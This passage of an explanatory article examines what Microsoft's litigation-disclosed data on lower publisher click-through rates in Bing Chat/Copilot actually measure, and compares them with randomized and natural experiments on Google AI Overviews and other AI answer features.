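# Microsoft's data on Copilot and publisher clicks: what the 94% figure measures and what other evidence shows

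## What was reported and how the figures became public

According to internal Microsoft data, people clicked on links to news publishers' sites far less often in Bing Chat, the company's AI chat product, than in Bing web search. Rijo (2026), in *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%*, put the gap at 51% to 94%, depending on the website. The article appeared on September 21, 2026 on PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing. Four days earlier, news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement had refiled, with fewer redactions, a court brief that cites Microsoft's measurements.

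The measure is the click-through rate (CTR), the share of a link's appearances that end in a click. If a link to a newspaper article appears 1,000 times in search results and people click it 50 times, its CTR is 5%. A CTR 94% lower is 0.3%, or three clicks per 1,000 appearances. The figure compares two products, and a publisher could see such a gap without losing anything like 94% of its visitors, since readers also come through other search engines and social media or go straight to the home page.

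### Search pages, AI answers and clicks

A search engine uses a crawler, a program that copies web pages, to build an index. When someone types a query, the engine ranks the pages in its index and returns a list of links, each with a title and a line or two of text. Readers who want the whole story usually have to click a link. A visit to a website that begins with a click on another site or service is called a referral.

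Publishers let search crawlers in because of those referrals. In its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026), The New York Times calls the arrangement a "value exchange" in which search engines may index its articles and in return direct people to its sites and apps. The visits bring in advertising revenue immediately. They also lead to subscriptions, because registered readers get a limited number of free articles before the Times asks them to pay. The Times says it has 50 to 100 million users of its digital content in an average week and more than 10 million subscribers. On those numbers, most of its weekly readers are not subscribers, and they are valuable to the paper mainly when they visit its pages.

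An AI answer is text that a system writes in reply to a query and shows above a list of links or in place of one. The text comes from a language model, a program that writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. The model's training data stops at some date, so for current news it needs grounding, which means fetching web text at the time of the query for the answer to draw on. The Times describes four steps: the system takes in the question, retrieves related documents, combines them with the question, and passes the result to the model, which writes a reply.

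OpenAI describes a similar sequence for ChatGPT's browsing function, according to PPC Land's report on the company's court papers. The question becomes a search query, Bing returns links and short snippets, and ChatGPT selects the pages that look relevant and only then requests them. By OpenAI's count, more than 96% of the instances of infringing copying that the publishers allege against this function involved only Bing's snippets, with no request to the publisher's site.

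Either way, the reader gets prose and has less reason to click the links, which may still be there. Microsoft sold the product partly on that basis. Its launch post (Microsoft, 2023) gave the example of someone baking a cake who needs an egg substitute and can get detailed instructions "without scrolling through multiple results". The Times also argues that a visible credit can itself discourage clicks, because a reader who sees the newspaper named as the source may trust the summary and not check it. That is a guess about reader behavior, but it can be tested.

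At least some Microsoft staff agree with the publishers that AI summaries reduce clicks and website visits. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) took the headline *Microsoft: AI Summarizes Results, Reducing Clicks & Website Visits* from a slide that James Murray, a senior product marketing manager at Microsoft, showed in a webinar. The slide was marketing material rather than a litigation position, and it did not quantify the effect.

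How often people click also depends on how easily they can see the links. Microsoft promised in its launch post that the new Bing would cite all its sources. The Daily News group, one of the plaintiffs, attached screenshots from early 2024 to its complaint. One of them, in *Exhibit 2, Part 2* (2026), shows a Copilot reply that reproduced a whole Chicago Tribune article a day after the newspaper put it online. The group's lawyers say the reply had no "prominent hyperlink" to the Tribune's site. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a citation can be a small link at the foot of an answer. The lawyers chose the screenshots, so we can't infer from them what a typical answer looked like. In a later, undated post, Microsoft said that Copilot's responses would now carry more prominent citations to publishers' content. A click-through rate from one period may therefore be a poor guide to the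 rate in another.

### From Bing Chat to Copilot

Microsoft launched its AI-powered Bing on February 7, 2023, as a limited preview with a waiting list. The chat feature ran on a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a company in which Microsoft is a major investor. In a post on May 4, 2023, Microsoft described the product as combining models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 with its own search index, an approach known as grounding, though the post did not use that term.

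The click data concern the Copilot product that began as Bing Chat, not the assistants of the same name in Microsoft's office software and cloud services. Microsoft introduced "Microsoft Copilot" as an everyday AI companion on September 21, 2023. On November 15, it announced that Bing Chat and its business version, Bing Chat Enterprise, would "simply become Copilot". The product left preview on December 1.

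This history explains why Rijo uses "Copilot" in his headline but "Bing Chat" in his account of the comparison. Lawyers in the case kept using the old name after it changed in November 2023, and in its June 2026 complaint the Times still described Bing Chat as "recently rebranded". The name alone therefore doesn't show that the data date from before the change.

### The case and the parties

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought their own suits. OpenAI asked to combine all the suits in one court in northern California, but most of the plaintiffs opposed combining them at all. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges, can send related lawsuits to one judge for the stages before trial. Its *Transfer Order* (2025), dated April 3, combined twelve suits in the Southern District of New York, where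 eight of them were already pending, six before Judge Sidney H. Stein. Stein's *Case Management Order No. 1* (2025) lists the combined litigation under docket number 25-md-3143.

Five news plaintiffs are behind the brief with the click data, and they are quite different businesses:

- The New York Times Company, which has more than 3,000 newsroom staff.
- The Daily News group, the publishers of eight regional newspapers: the Chicago Tribune, the New York Daily News, the Denver Post, the Pioneer Press, two Florida titles (the Sun-Sentinel and the Orlando Sentinel) and two in California (the Mercury News and the Orange County Register).
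- Ziff Davis, which owns technology, games and health sites such as CNET, PCMag, IGN and Everyday Health. It sued OpenAI on April 24, 2025, three weeks after the transfer order, and its case later joined the others.
- The Center for Investigative Reporting, a publisher that runs Mother Jones and Reveal.
- The Intercept, a news site.

Only the first three appear in the click comparison as PPC Land describes it. The 94% in the headline comes from Ziff Davis.

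Microsoft's figures on how often people clicked on the plaintiffs' links reached the publishers through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang supervises discovery in this case. The panel had predicted that it would be "overlapping, complex, and voluminous".

### From black bars to numbers

On Friday, September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers each asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a court can give when the material facts are not in genuine dispute. Much of the argument concerns fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. US courts often let parties file confidential business material under seal and give the public a redacted copy, and the click data first appeared in this form. According to PPC Land's account, the redacted filings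 showed that Microsoft had recorded lower click-through rates for Copilot than for conventional Bing search on the domains of the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis. The redactions hid the figures and one of the five kinds of copying that the publishers alleged.

The existence of the comparison was public almost two weeks before its results. On September 17 the publishers refiled the brief, as docket entry 1977-1, without most of the redactions. The first headlines focused on employees' remarks rather than the click data. That same day, Katz (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*, reported on the entertainment news site TheWrap what OpenAI and Microsoft employees had written privately about the threat to journalism. Rijo's September 21 article led with the click data in a longer round-up of that week's legal news. On September 28 the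 trade site Search Engine Journal published Southern (2026), *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer*, which paired the Microsoft data with an OpenAI engineer's remark that users "won't click" links.

The two trade sites presented the same data differently. Rijo's headline describes Copilot as "cutting" publisher clicks, which is a claim about cause. Southern's summary refers to lower CTRs in Bing Chat than in search, which is closer to what Microsoft compared.

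The percentages in circulation come from press reports of a brief in which the publishers' lawyers ask the court to rule in their favor. Microsoft measured the figures, the lawyers chose which ones to put in the brief, and journalists then chose from those. Rijo stresses that these are a platform's measurements of its own products, not estimates from a vendor with an interest in the answer. That is a strength, because Microsoft had no obvious motive to exaggerate how rarely its chat users click. But the lawyers had good reason to pick comparisons that helped their case, and no duty to include ones that didn't.

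Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, noted on September 22 that more documents could still be unsealed. The publishers have since made more of the record public, filing a second updated public version of the brief on October 16. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026), an entry in a tracker of AI copyright cases, reports that this version still withholds three full pages, the number of web pages that a Microsoft crawler allegedly collected for OpenAI, and the sums that OpenAI allegedly paid for the crawler and for a copy of the Bing index. The entry also lists "trading" articles among the alleged infringements, which is probably the category that was redacted on September 4.

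The publishers filed their 76-page opposition to the defendants' motions on October 23. The full text is under seal and the public copy is redacted, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Judge Stein had not yet ruled as of November 2, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

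## How Microsoft's click-through comparison works

Microsoft compared each domain's click-through rate in Bing web search with its rate in Bing Chat. Rijo gives the results as one range for each publisher. The last column of the table restates each range as the number of clicks Bing Chat would bring for every 100 from Bing search if the site's links appeared equally often in both.

| Publisher | CTR in Bing Chat, compared with Bing search | Clicks from Bing Chat per 100 from search |
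|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 87% to 93% lower | 7 to 13 |
| Daily News group | 83% to 91% lower | 9 to 17 |
| Ziff Davis | 51% to 94% lower | 6 to 49 |

The 94% figure is the top of the Ziff Davis range. At the bottom of that range, people clicked about half as often in Bing Chat as in search. Rijo doesn't name the site at either end and gives no average, so 94% could be an outlier or close to typical. Ziff Davis sued over content from more than 45 properties, according to PPC Land's earlier article on the case, and among that many sites the extremes can be far from the middle.

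Low click counts may also have widened the Ziff Davis range. If a site's links have a CTR of 5% in search and appear only 200 times in Bing Chat, one click there gives a rate of 0.5%, which is 90% lower than in search, while five clicks give 2.5%, which is 50% lower. Four more clicks would move the site almost from one end of the range to the other. The press reports don't give the counts, so readers can't tell whether something similar happened.

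The newspaper results are harder to attribute to chance, because every figure for the Times's properties and the Daily News group's domains lies between 83% and 93%. Such close agreement suggests a common cause. People in a chat may seldom want the article itself, but a quirk in how Microsoft counted links would also affect all the newspapers similarly.

### A rate and a total

A site's visits from a product equal the number of times its links appear multiplied by the CTR, and Microsoft's percentages cover only the CTR. Some press coverage has confused the two. Rijo writes that clicks "fell" by these percentages, and the caption on his article's illustration includes the phrase "94% fewer referrals". Referrals would drop by 94% only if all appearances of a site's links moved from search to chat and their number stayed the same.

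A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a newspaper's links appear 2 million times a month in Bing search with a CTR of 5%, bringing 100,000 visits. Then a tenth of those appearances move to Bing Chat, where the CTR is 90% lower, at 0.5%. The 1.8 million appearances left in search bring 90,000 visits, and the 200,000 in chat bring 1,000, so the newspaper loses 9% of its visits from Bing. If Bing originally supplied 5% of the newspaper's readers, the newspaper's total audience shrinks by less than half a percent.

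Visits can even rise while the average CTR falls. If nobody gives up searching, and Bing Chat adds a million new appearances at 0.5%, the newspaper gets 105,000 visits instead of 100,000, but its CTR across both products drops from 5% to 3.5%.

According to PPC Land, OpenAI's economist Avi Goldfarb analyzed data on individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT had no impact on visits to the plaintiffs' websites. He measured total visits, and for a different product, so his finding doesn't contradict Microsoft's figures. A large gap in CTR is compatible with a negligible change in visits if few searches have moved to chat, or if most chat queries would never have been searches.

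### What the press reports leave out

Rijo reports the ranges but little about how Microsoft produced them. His account lacks:

- the dates of the measurements, and whether the figures for both products cover the same months
- the number of queries, link appearances and clicks
- Microsoft's definition of a link shown
- any indication of whether people asked the two products similar things
- the click-through rates themselves, as opposed to the differences between them

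A CTR that is 90% lower could mean a drop from 10% to 1% or from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the first would matter much more to a publisher. The answers to all of these questions may be in Microsoft's internal documents or in the brief. PayAuthors' summary of the October 16 version doesn't mention the click comparison.

Publishers can't easily fill the gaps from their own records. Microsoft began adding a report on AI answers to Bing Webmaster Tools, its dashboard for site owners. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Webmaster Tools AI Performance Report Beta* describes the test version, which listed a site's citations by day, the pages cited and the "grounding queries" behind them, going back about three months, but included no click data. Search Engine Land, another trade site, complained that every publisher wants to know how the click-through rate of AI products compares with that of web search.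 A site owner could estimate a rough rate by dividing its own count of visits from Copilot by Microsoft's count of citations. That estimate would cover only recent months, and the definition of a citation might not match the one used for the figures in the brief.

The dates matter because both the product and its users changed. During the 2023 preview, many people using Bing Chat were presumably trying out a novelty and had little reason to open a newspaper article, so data from those months could overstate the gap for ordinary use. The more prominent citations that Microsoft later promised should have narrowed the gap, while better answers would have widened it. If the search and chat figures came from different periods, a big news event in one of them could also widen or narrow the gap.

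### Differences in what people asked

People type different things into a search engine and a chatbot. *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents* (2023), a paper on adding AI assistants to search engines, notes that traditional search is sufficient when searchers know exactly what they want. Someone who types a newspaper's name into Bing to reach its home page is one example. Such searches, called navigational queries, very often end in a click, and few people would make them in a chatbot.

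Navigational queries could inflate Microsoft's figures considerably. Imagine that a newspaper's links appear 1,000 times in search. In 100 of those cases the person was looking for the newspaper by name, and half of them click. In the other 900 the person had a question about the news, and 2% click. That makes 68 clicks, a CTR of 6.8%. Now imagine that the links appear 1,000 times in chat, all in reply to questions about the news, with a CTR of 1%. The overall CTR is 85% lower in chat than in search, but for questions about the news it is only 50% lower. These numbers are invented, but they show that a different mix of queries alone could turn a moderate gap into one as large as the newspapers'.

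The mix of questions could also have the opposite effect. Many searches are for a sports score or a date, which the snippet under a link may already contain, so people don't click. If people used Bing Chat mainly for research, they would have had more reason than the average searcher to look at sources, and the gap for the same kinds of questions would be larger than the reported one.

Some evidence on query mix comes from a comparison of ChatGPT and Google. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used browsing records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. It found that a visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for differences in purpose, based on the other kinds of website a household visited in the fifteen minutes before and after. It also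 remained when they compared the same household's use of both products. So the gap probably isn't just due to ChatGPT attracting people or tasks that produce few clicks. The adjustment for purpose is rough, though, because the researchers couldn't see what anyone had typed. Microsoft had the text of the queries in both of its products and could have compared similar queries.

By those figures, the rate for ChatGPT is 83% lower than for Google, and 83% is also the bottom of the Daily News range. The match means little, because Shi and colleagues counted whether a session led to any outside website, whereas Microsoft measured clicks per appearance of a particular site's links. A ChatGPT session can also contain several questions, and some sessions involve no web search, so they may offer nothing to click.

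The search results in Microsoft's comparison may not be plain lists of links either. By the time of the 2023 paper, Bing and Google had begun placing AI answers on their results pages for some queries. If Microsoft's figures for Bing search include such pages, and the AI answers reduced clicks, then the baseline is already lowered, and the gap between Bing Chat and a traditional results page would be wider than Microsoft reported.

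### What counts as a link, and where it appears

A leaked OpenAI file shows how much the click-through rate (CTR) depends on which links are counted. According to MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links*, the file counts appearances and clicks separately for each place where ChatGPT displays links. One of the best-performing pages had 610,775 appearances and 4,238 clicks, a CTR of 0.69%. Links in the main response appeared very often but had a tiny CTR, while links in the sidebar and citations appeared less often and had a CTR of 6% to 10%. An analyst who counted only the sidebar and citations would get a rate roughly ten times the overall one.

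Nobody outside the case knows which links Microsoft counted as shown in Bing Chat. If it counted every citation in an answer, including those the reader never scrolled down to see, the chat CTR would be lower and the gap wider. Counting only links that the reader uncovered by opening a list of sources would narrow the gap. The same uncertainty applies to search, where links at the bottom of a results page may or may not count as shown.

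People are more likely to click a link at the top of a page than a small number at the end of a paragraph. A comparison of Bing Chat as built with search doesn't need to correct for this, because link placement is part of the product. But testing whether a prose answer by itself satisfies readers would require comparing links of similar prominence. *New revelations in human & AI ‘Fair Use’ data tug of war* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a February 2023 remark from the unsealed documents in which an OpenAI engineer wrote that users "won't click" links, however prominent. The leaked file doesn't necessarily refute this, because people who look through a sidebar of sources have probably already decided that they want one.

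The number of links also matters, and the reported figure could easily be too low if chat answers show fewer links than search pages. Suppose 100 searches each produce a page with ten links, and people make 50 clicks. That is 1,000 link appearances and a CTR of 5%. If 100 chat questions produce answers with four links each, and people make 4 clicks, the CTR is 1%. The CTR is 80% lower in chat, but the number of clicks per query is 92% lower, which is closer to what publishers as a group care about.

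Repeated citations, by contrast, would widen the measured gap if Microsoft counted every link as shown. An answer may draw on one article in three sentences and link to it each time, but a reader who wants the article needs only one of those links. Counting all three would turn a chat CTR of 1.5% per article into 0.5% per link. Compared with a search CTR of 5%, the chat CTR would then be 90% lower instead of 70% lower.

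### From a lower rate to a net loss of clicks

Even a perfectly measured CTR gap isn't enough to calculate how many clicks a publisher lost, because some chat queries would never have been searches. Someone who asks Bing Chat to explain a news story might otherwise have searched for it, asked a friend, or not bothered. The displaced share is the proportion of chat queries that would otherwise have been ordinary web searches.

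Let s be the CTR in search, r the fall in CTR from search to chat, and d the displaced share. Suppose that people make N chat queries and that a publisher's link appears once in each answer. The clicks from chat number N × s × (1 − r). Without the chat product, people would have made N × d searches, and the publisher would have received N × d × s clicks. The net loss, as a share of the clicks those searches would have produced, is:

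net loss = 1 − (1 − r) / d

The search CTR cancels out, so the missing rates don't matter for this calculation.

Suppose there are 1,000 chat queries, the search CTR is 5%, and the chat CTR is 90% lower. The publisher gets 5 clicks from chat. If every chat query replaced a search, the publisher would otherwise have had 50 clicks, so it loses 90%. One available figure for a lower displaced share is 37.2%, the proportion of Copilot users in a Microsoft survey who would otherwise have used conventional web search. At that share, the chat queries replaced 372 searches that would have produced 18.6 clicks, so the loss is about 73%.

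At the bottom of the Ziff Davis range, the publisher gains clicks instead of losing them, even though its click-through rate falls by 51%. Chat brings 24.5 clicks, about 32% more than the 18.6 that the displaced searches would have brought.

| Fall in CTR (r) | Displaced share (d) | Net change in clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 90% loss |
| 90% | 37.2% | about 73% loss |
| 51% | 37.2% | about 32% gain |

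This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened to any publisher. It treats a share of survey respondents as a share of queries, although some people use Copilot far more than others. It also assumes that the publisher's link appears as often in a chat answer as it would have on the results page of a displaced search, and that displaced queries would have had the same search CTR as other queries.

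Equal exposure is doubtful, partly because one chat query can replace several searches. *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (2025) compared how people worked through search tasks with Bing and with Bing Copilot. Two participants pasted the whole task into Copilot. Another said that with Bing they had to open each link and pull out the useful points themselves. If each chat query replaces two searches, the publisher loses twice as many search clicks, and the 32% gain becomes a loss of about 34%.

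Copilot also doesn't pass the user's words straight to the search engine. In testimony excerpted by the US Department of Justice, Michael Schechter, a Bing vice president, described Copilot making its own search query from a conversation about pizza restaurants. He said it might not know how to make the best query. Copilot may therefore find different pages than the user would have found by searching Bing directly, and a publisher could appear more or less often.

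Assuming that the displaced searches were average may overstate the loss. People might use chat mainly for quick factual questions that rarely led to a click anyway. If the displaced searches had half the usual CTR, they would have produced 9.3 clicks instead of 18.6, and the loss with a 90% fall would be 46% instead of 73%. If they were searches that usually led to a news site, the loss would be more than 73%.

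Under this formula, a publisher gains clicks only if the displaced share, d, is smaller than 1 − r. The smallest fall for any Daily News domain was 83%, so under the same assumptions every newspaper in the comparison loses clicks once more than 17% of chat queries replace searches. For the least affected Ziff Davis site, the threshold is 49%. The survey figure would therefore have to be far off for the newspapers to gain clicks, but a fairly modest error could mean that the Ziff Davis site loses them.

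Browsing records offer some mixed evidence that ChatGPT displaces conventional search. Shi and colleagues followed 45,386 households and compared those that took up ChatGPT with those that did so later. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly, but by weeks 20 to 30 they had fallen by about 39% of their earlier average. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts. The researchers compared existing users who gained the feature that day with people who had been using Google's Gemini. They detected no overall change in conventional searching, but households that had searched little beforehand cut their weekly searches by about 36%.

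These percentages cannot be used as d in the formula, because they measure the share of searches that disappeared, while d is the share of chat queries that replaced a search. For example, a household that makes 40 chat queries a week and drops 4 of its 10 weekly searches has cut its searches by 40%, but only 10% of its chat queries replaced a search. If the CTR were 90% lower in chat than in search, a publisher would get as many clicks from that household as before.

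### What platform logs can establish

Microsoft can count clicks in its own products better than anyone else because it runs both of them and can record each link it shows and whether the user clicked it. Outside researchers have to reconstruct this information. Shi and colleagues worked from records in which a single ChatGPT conversation can produce many page loads. They grouped these into sessions, starting a new one after a gap of more than an hour. They then inferred each visit's source from its timing and the referrer, the web address that a browser passes on when someone follows a link. They couldn't attribute visits that arrived without a referrer.

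Logs are also more reliable than asking people, who may not remember what they clicked. If Microsoft defined its terms sensibly and applied them to both products, its data are strong evidence that these publishers' links got far fewer clicks per appearance in Bing Chat than in Bing search.

The cause of a low CTR in chat is harder to establish. AI answers may satisfy readers who would otherwise have opened an article, or people may use chat for questions that they never wanted an article to answer. The click counts could be identical in both cases, but the publisher loses something only in the first. Logs of this kind also miss later visits that don't come from a click. Someone who reads an answer that credits the Chicago Tribune and types in the newspaper's address the next day is recorded as not having clicked.

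Separating these explanations requires knowing what similar people would have done without the chat product. The cleanest method is to decide at random who sees AI answers. Researchers have done this with Google, and one such experiment found that AI answers reduced publisher clicks by 39.8%. Without an experiment, an analyst can look for a change that users didn't choose, such as the February 2025 opening of ChatGPT's search feature. Microsoft's waiting list for the new Bing may have offered a similar opportunity in 2023. Microsoft could have compared people who had just received access with people still waiting for it, which would have been a reasonable comparison, particularly if it let people in without regard to how they used search. Counting each group's clicks to news sites, from search and chat combined, would have come much closer to measuring the effect on publishers. Nothing in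 Rijo's account suggests that Microsoft did this.

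## Experiments on AI answers and clicks

Randomly choosing who sees AI answers can separate the effect of those answers on clicks from differences in who uses a product and what they ask. The two groups will on average have the same habits and ask the same kinds of questions, so with enough people, a large difference in clicks must come from the AI answers.

Experiments are easier to run on Google than on a chatbot because researchers can hide AI Overviews, the AI answers that Google shows above its search results, and leave the rest of the results page unchanged.

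### Hiding Google's AI Overviews

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) built a Chrome extension that recorded participants' searches and clicks. For some participants, it also removed the AI overview whenever Google produced one, and the links underneath moved up to fill the space.

The participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and their browsing history had to show regular use. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 entered the trial, which ran in January and February 2026. The trial's registration, Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), gives a target of about 1,500 participants.

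The extension assigned each person at random to one of three conditions for two weeks. The control group of 396 people saw Google as usual, and another 374 saw it without overviews. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, every time they searched. The groups were similar in age, earlier browsing and attitudes to AI. More than 95% of the people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so few could have changed their behavior because they guessed the study's purpose.

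The main outcome was the number of non-ad clicks per search on links to outside websites, including sources cited inside the overview. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) puts the reduction at 39.8%, revised from 38% in the paper's April 2026 version.

According to PPC Land's account of the revision, the control and hidden-overview groups made 68,089 searches, and about 41% of them triggered an overview or would have done so. On those searches, people made an average of 0.37 clicks per search with the overview and 0.62 without it. With the overview, 73% of the searches ended with no click to an outside site, compared with 54% when it was hidden. Measured from the 0.37 figure, hiding the overview raised clicks by about 68%.

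Searches that triggered no overview served as a check. The extension changed nothing on those pages, so the two groups should have clicked equally often. In the April version, they made 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, a difference small enough to be chance. Liu (2026) cites a second randomized experiment, by Wang and colleagues, in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*. It also found about 40% fewer clicks on searches with an overview.

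The April figures also show that a comparison without random assignment would have overstated the effect of overviews only slightly. In the control group, searches with an overview averaged 0.38 clicks and searches without one averaged 0.63, a gap of 0.25. In the hidden-overview group, queries that would have triggered an overview averaged 0.61 clicks, so the overview accounted for 0.23 of the gap and the kind of query for only 0.02. This is mildly reassuring about observational work such as *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which recorded clicks on results in 8% of visits with an overview and 15% without, and which makes no causal claim. It's less reassuring about Microsoft's data, because people choose what to take to a chatbot, whereas Google decides which queries get an overview.

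### How precise the 39.8% is

The experiment isn't precise enough to justify the decimal. If overviews had no effect, a difference as large as the one in the April version would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, so the direction of the effect isn't in doubt, but its size is less certain. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those who saw overviews averaged 15.95 clicks on searches that triggered one. Those whose overviews were hidden averaged 7.56 more, with a standard error of 2.03 and a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6 to 11.5. Treating the 15.95 as exact, overviews removed between 18% and 42% of these clicks, with a central estimate of 32%. This is lower than 38% because the hidden-overview group made slightly fewer searches that would trigger an overview.

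The reduction also applies only to searches with an overview. Across all searches in the April data, people made 19% fewer clicks per search with overviews switched on (0.52) than with them hidden (0.64). That percentage will grow if Google shows overviews more often.

Nearly all the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google placed more than 87% of them. In the April version, an overview in that position cut clicks by 47%, from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, while overviews further down had no measurable effect. Google chooses the position, though, so the queries may also differ between positions.

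The effect also seems to depend on the type of query. PPC Land reports that hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks per search on informational queries, which made up 71% of the sample. The effect on navigational and transactional queries was indistinguishable from zero, but those estimates are noisy because there were fewer such queries. News questions are mostly informational, so news sites may be more exposed than average. However, the 39.8% figure covers all kinds of outside websites and doesn't measure the effect on newspapers specifically.

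Two weeks may be too short to show whether people learn to scroll past the overview or come to rely on it more. In Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen said that about 60% of participants kept the extension after the two weeks. The researchers then swapped the conditions, so that people who had seen overviews lost them and the others got them back. Sen said the results were consistent with those of the first period.

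### Google's objections and what users thought

Google disputes that its AI features are reducing traffic to websites. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, it says that total clicks from its search results have been "relatively stable year-over-year", that people search more because of AI Overviews, and that fewer of them click straight back. A stable total is compatible with the experiment, since searches could have grown for other reasons while overviews reduced clicks per search.

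It is less clear whether overviews make people search more. People with overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, and people without them made about 93. Agarwal and Sen treat this as no difference, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12 fewer searches with overviews to 22 more, so overviews may have moderately increased searching. People with overviews still made fewer clicks in total, so any extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks.

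The experiment contradicts Google more directly on the quality of clicks. If overviews mainly removed worthless visits, the extra visits in the hidden-overview group should have lowered that group's average visit quality. But the groups didn't differ meaningfully in how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed. Sen acknowledged in the interview that Google may be measuring something else, such as purchases, which the extension couldn't observe.

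In a survey at the end of the experiment, people with and without overviews gave nearly identical scores out of five for satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. The survey did detect a large difference for the AI Mode group, whose satisfaction was 1.14 points lower, but Agarwal thinks it may have missed a small one. Someone who saved a few seconds on a search may not remember it two weeks later. People who saw overviews clicked less, so the overviews presumably answered some of their questions, but the survey suggests they would have been about as content to open a web page.

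### One website leaves Google's AI answers

Agarwal and Sen removed AI Overviews from readers' search results, whereas a test in September 2026 removed one website from the overviews. On August 31, Google had made a setting available to all site owners that keeps a site's content and links out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Sites that use it get no traffic from those features, but Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that their ranking in ordinary results won't suffer. Cyrus Shepard turned the setting on for 28 days on the site of Zyppy, a search engine optimization consultancy.

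Shepard (2026), in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, estimated that Google's AI features had supplied about 21% of the site's clicks from Google. Google did not then report clicks from AI answers separately, so he inferred them by comparing the site's total clicks before, during and after the opt-out. Before the test, the site appeared in AI answers 500 to 1,000 times a day, about 10% of all its appearances in Google. He estimated that these appearances had a click-through rate (CTR) of 0.9%, with a reasonable range of 0.7% to 1.1%, compared with about 0.4% for the site overall. With a CTR more than twice the average, 10% of appearances would account for a little over a fifth of the clicks.

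Shepard also found that the site's ordinary listings drew about 2.3% more clicks while AI answers were citing it. He calls this a halo effect and suggests that people trust a name more when they see it twice on a page.

Shepard's figures imply that the site got only 20 to 40 clicks a day from Google, including roughly 5 to 9 from AI answers. A 2.3% lift in the ordinary listings would be 10 to 20 clicks over the 28 days. Total clicks from those listings would typically vary by 20 to 30 between 28-day periods by chance alone, so the lift could easily be noise. The 21% figure is too large to dismiss in the same way.

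But there was no comparison site, so anything else that changed in September could have moved the total. *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Shepard as saying that a couple of new posts and searches for the brand had raised the site's average position. Zyppy also isn't a typical publisher. Shepard says the firm has worked on winning citations in AI answers, and he warns readers not to assume the numbers apply to their own sites.

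A larger sample isn't available because hardly any sites have opted out. Liu found that a week after the setting opened, AI Overviews were still citing more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers, the sites with the most reason to opt out. Zyppy is the only one whose owner has publicly reported using the setting. Liu's data confirm that it worked. Shortly before August 31, overviews cited Zyppy on 6 of the 10 results pages where it ranked in the top ten, but during the opt-out they cited it on none of 7 such pages.

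Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, reported on December 1 that Google's dashboard for site owners now gives clicks and click-through rates for both features. Site owners therefore no longer need to run such a test to count these clicks. The dashboard can't show a halo effect, or how many clicks a site would get if Google showed no overviews.

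That last point is why Zyppy's result doesn't conflict with the 39.8%. Once an overview is on the page, a site does better if it is cited there, but all sites together may still have done better without the overview. In a later article on their experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews attracted only about 8% of clicks. A publisher that opts out gives up its part of that 8% and doesn't get back the readers who stop at the overview.

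### Experiments elsewhere

The Washington Post tested AI answers in its own site search in October and November 2024. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the results for 37,561 readers. Everyone searched the newspaper's archive, and 10,922 randomly chosen readers also got an AI answer with links to up to five articles, shown above the usual results.

Readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened 6% more articles per reader. Their next action after a search was 21 percentage points less likely to be a click on an ordinary result, 14 points more likely to be a click on a cited article, and 11 points more likely to be another search without opening an article.

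This is the only one of these experiments confined to news, and it shows that a lower click rate can go with more reading. But every follow-up search stayed within the Post's own archive, so any extra clicks went to the Post, an advantage it lacks on Google or Copilot. Lee and colleagues point out that a service drawing on many publishers may get the extra searches without sending any of those publishers more readers.

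Other researchers have used natural experiments, in which a company's decisions create comparable groups without random assignment. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in other languages and estimated that overviews cut traffic to the English articles by about 15%. An effect smaller than 40% is expected, since many visits to Wikipedia don't begin with a search that triggers an overview.

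Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found the opposite on Reddit, where overviews increased engagement. A summary may replace an encyclopedia entry more easily than a Reddit discussion. But AI Mode later erased most of the gain, which suggests that page layout also matters.

### Why Microsoft's gaps are larger

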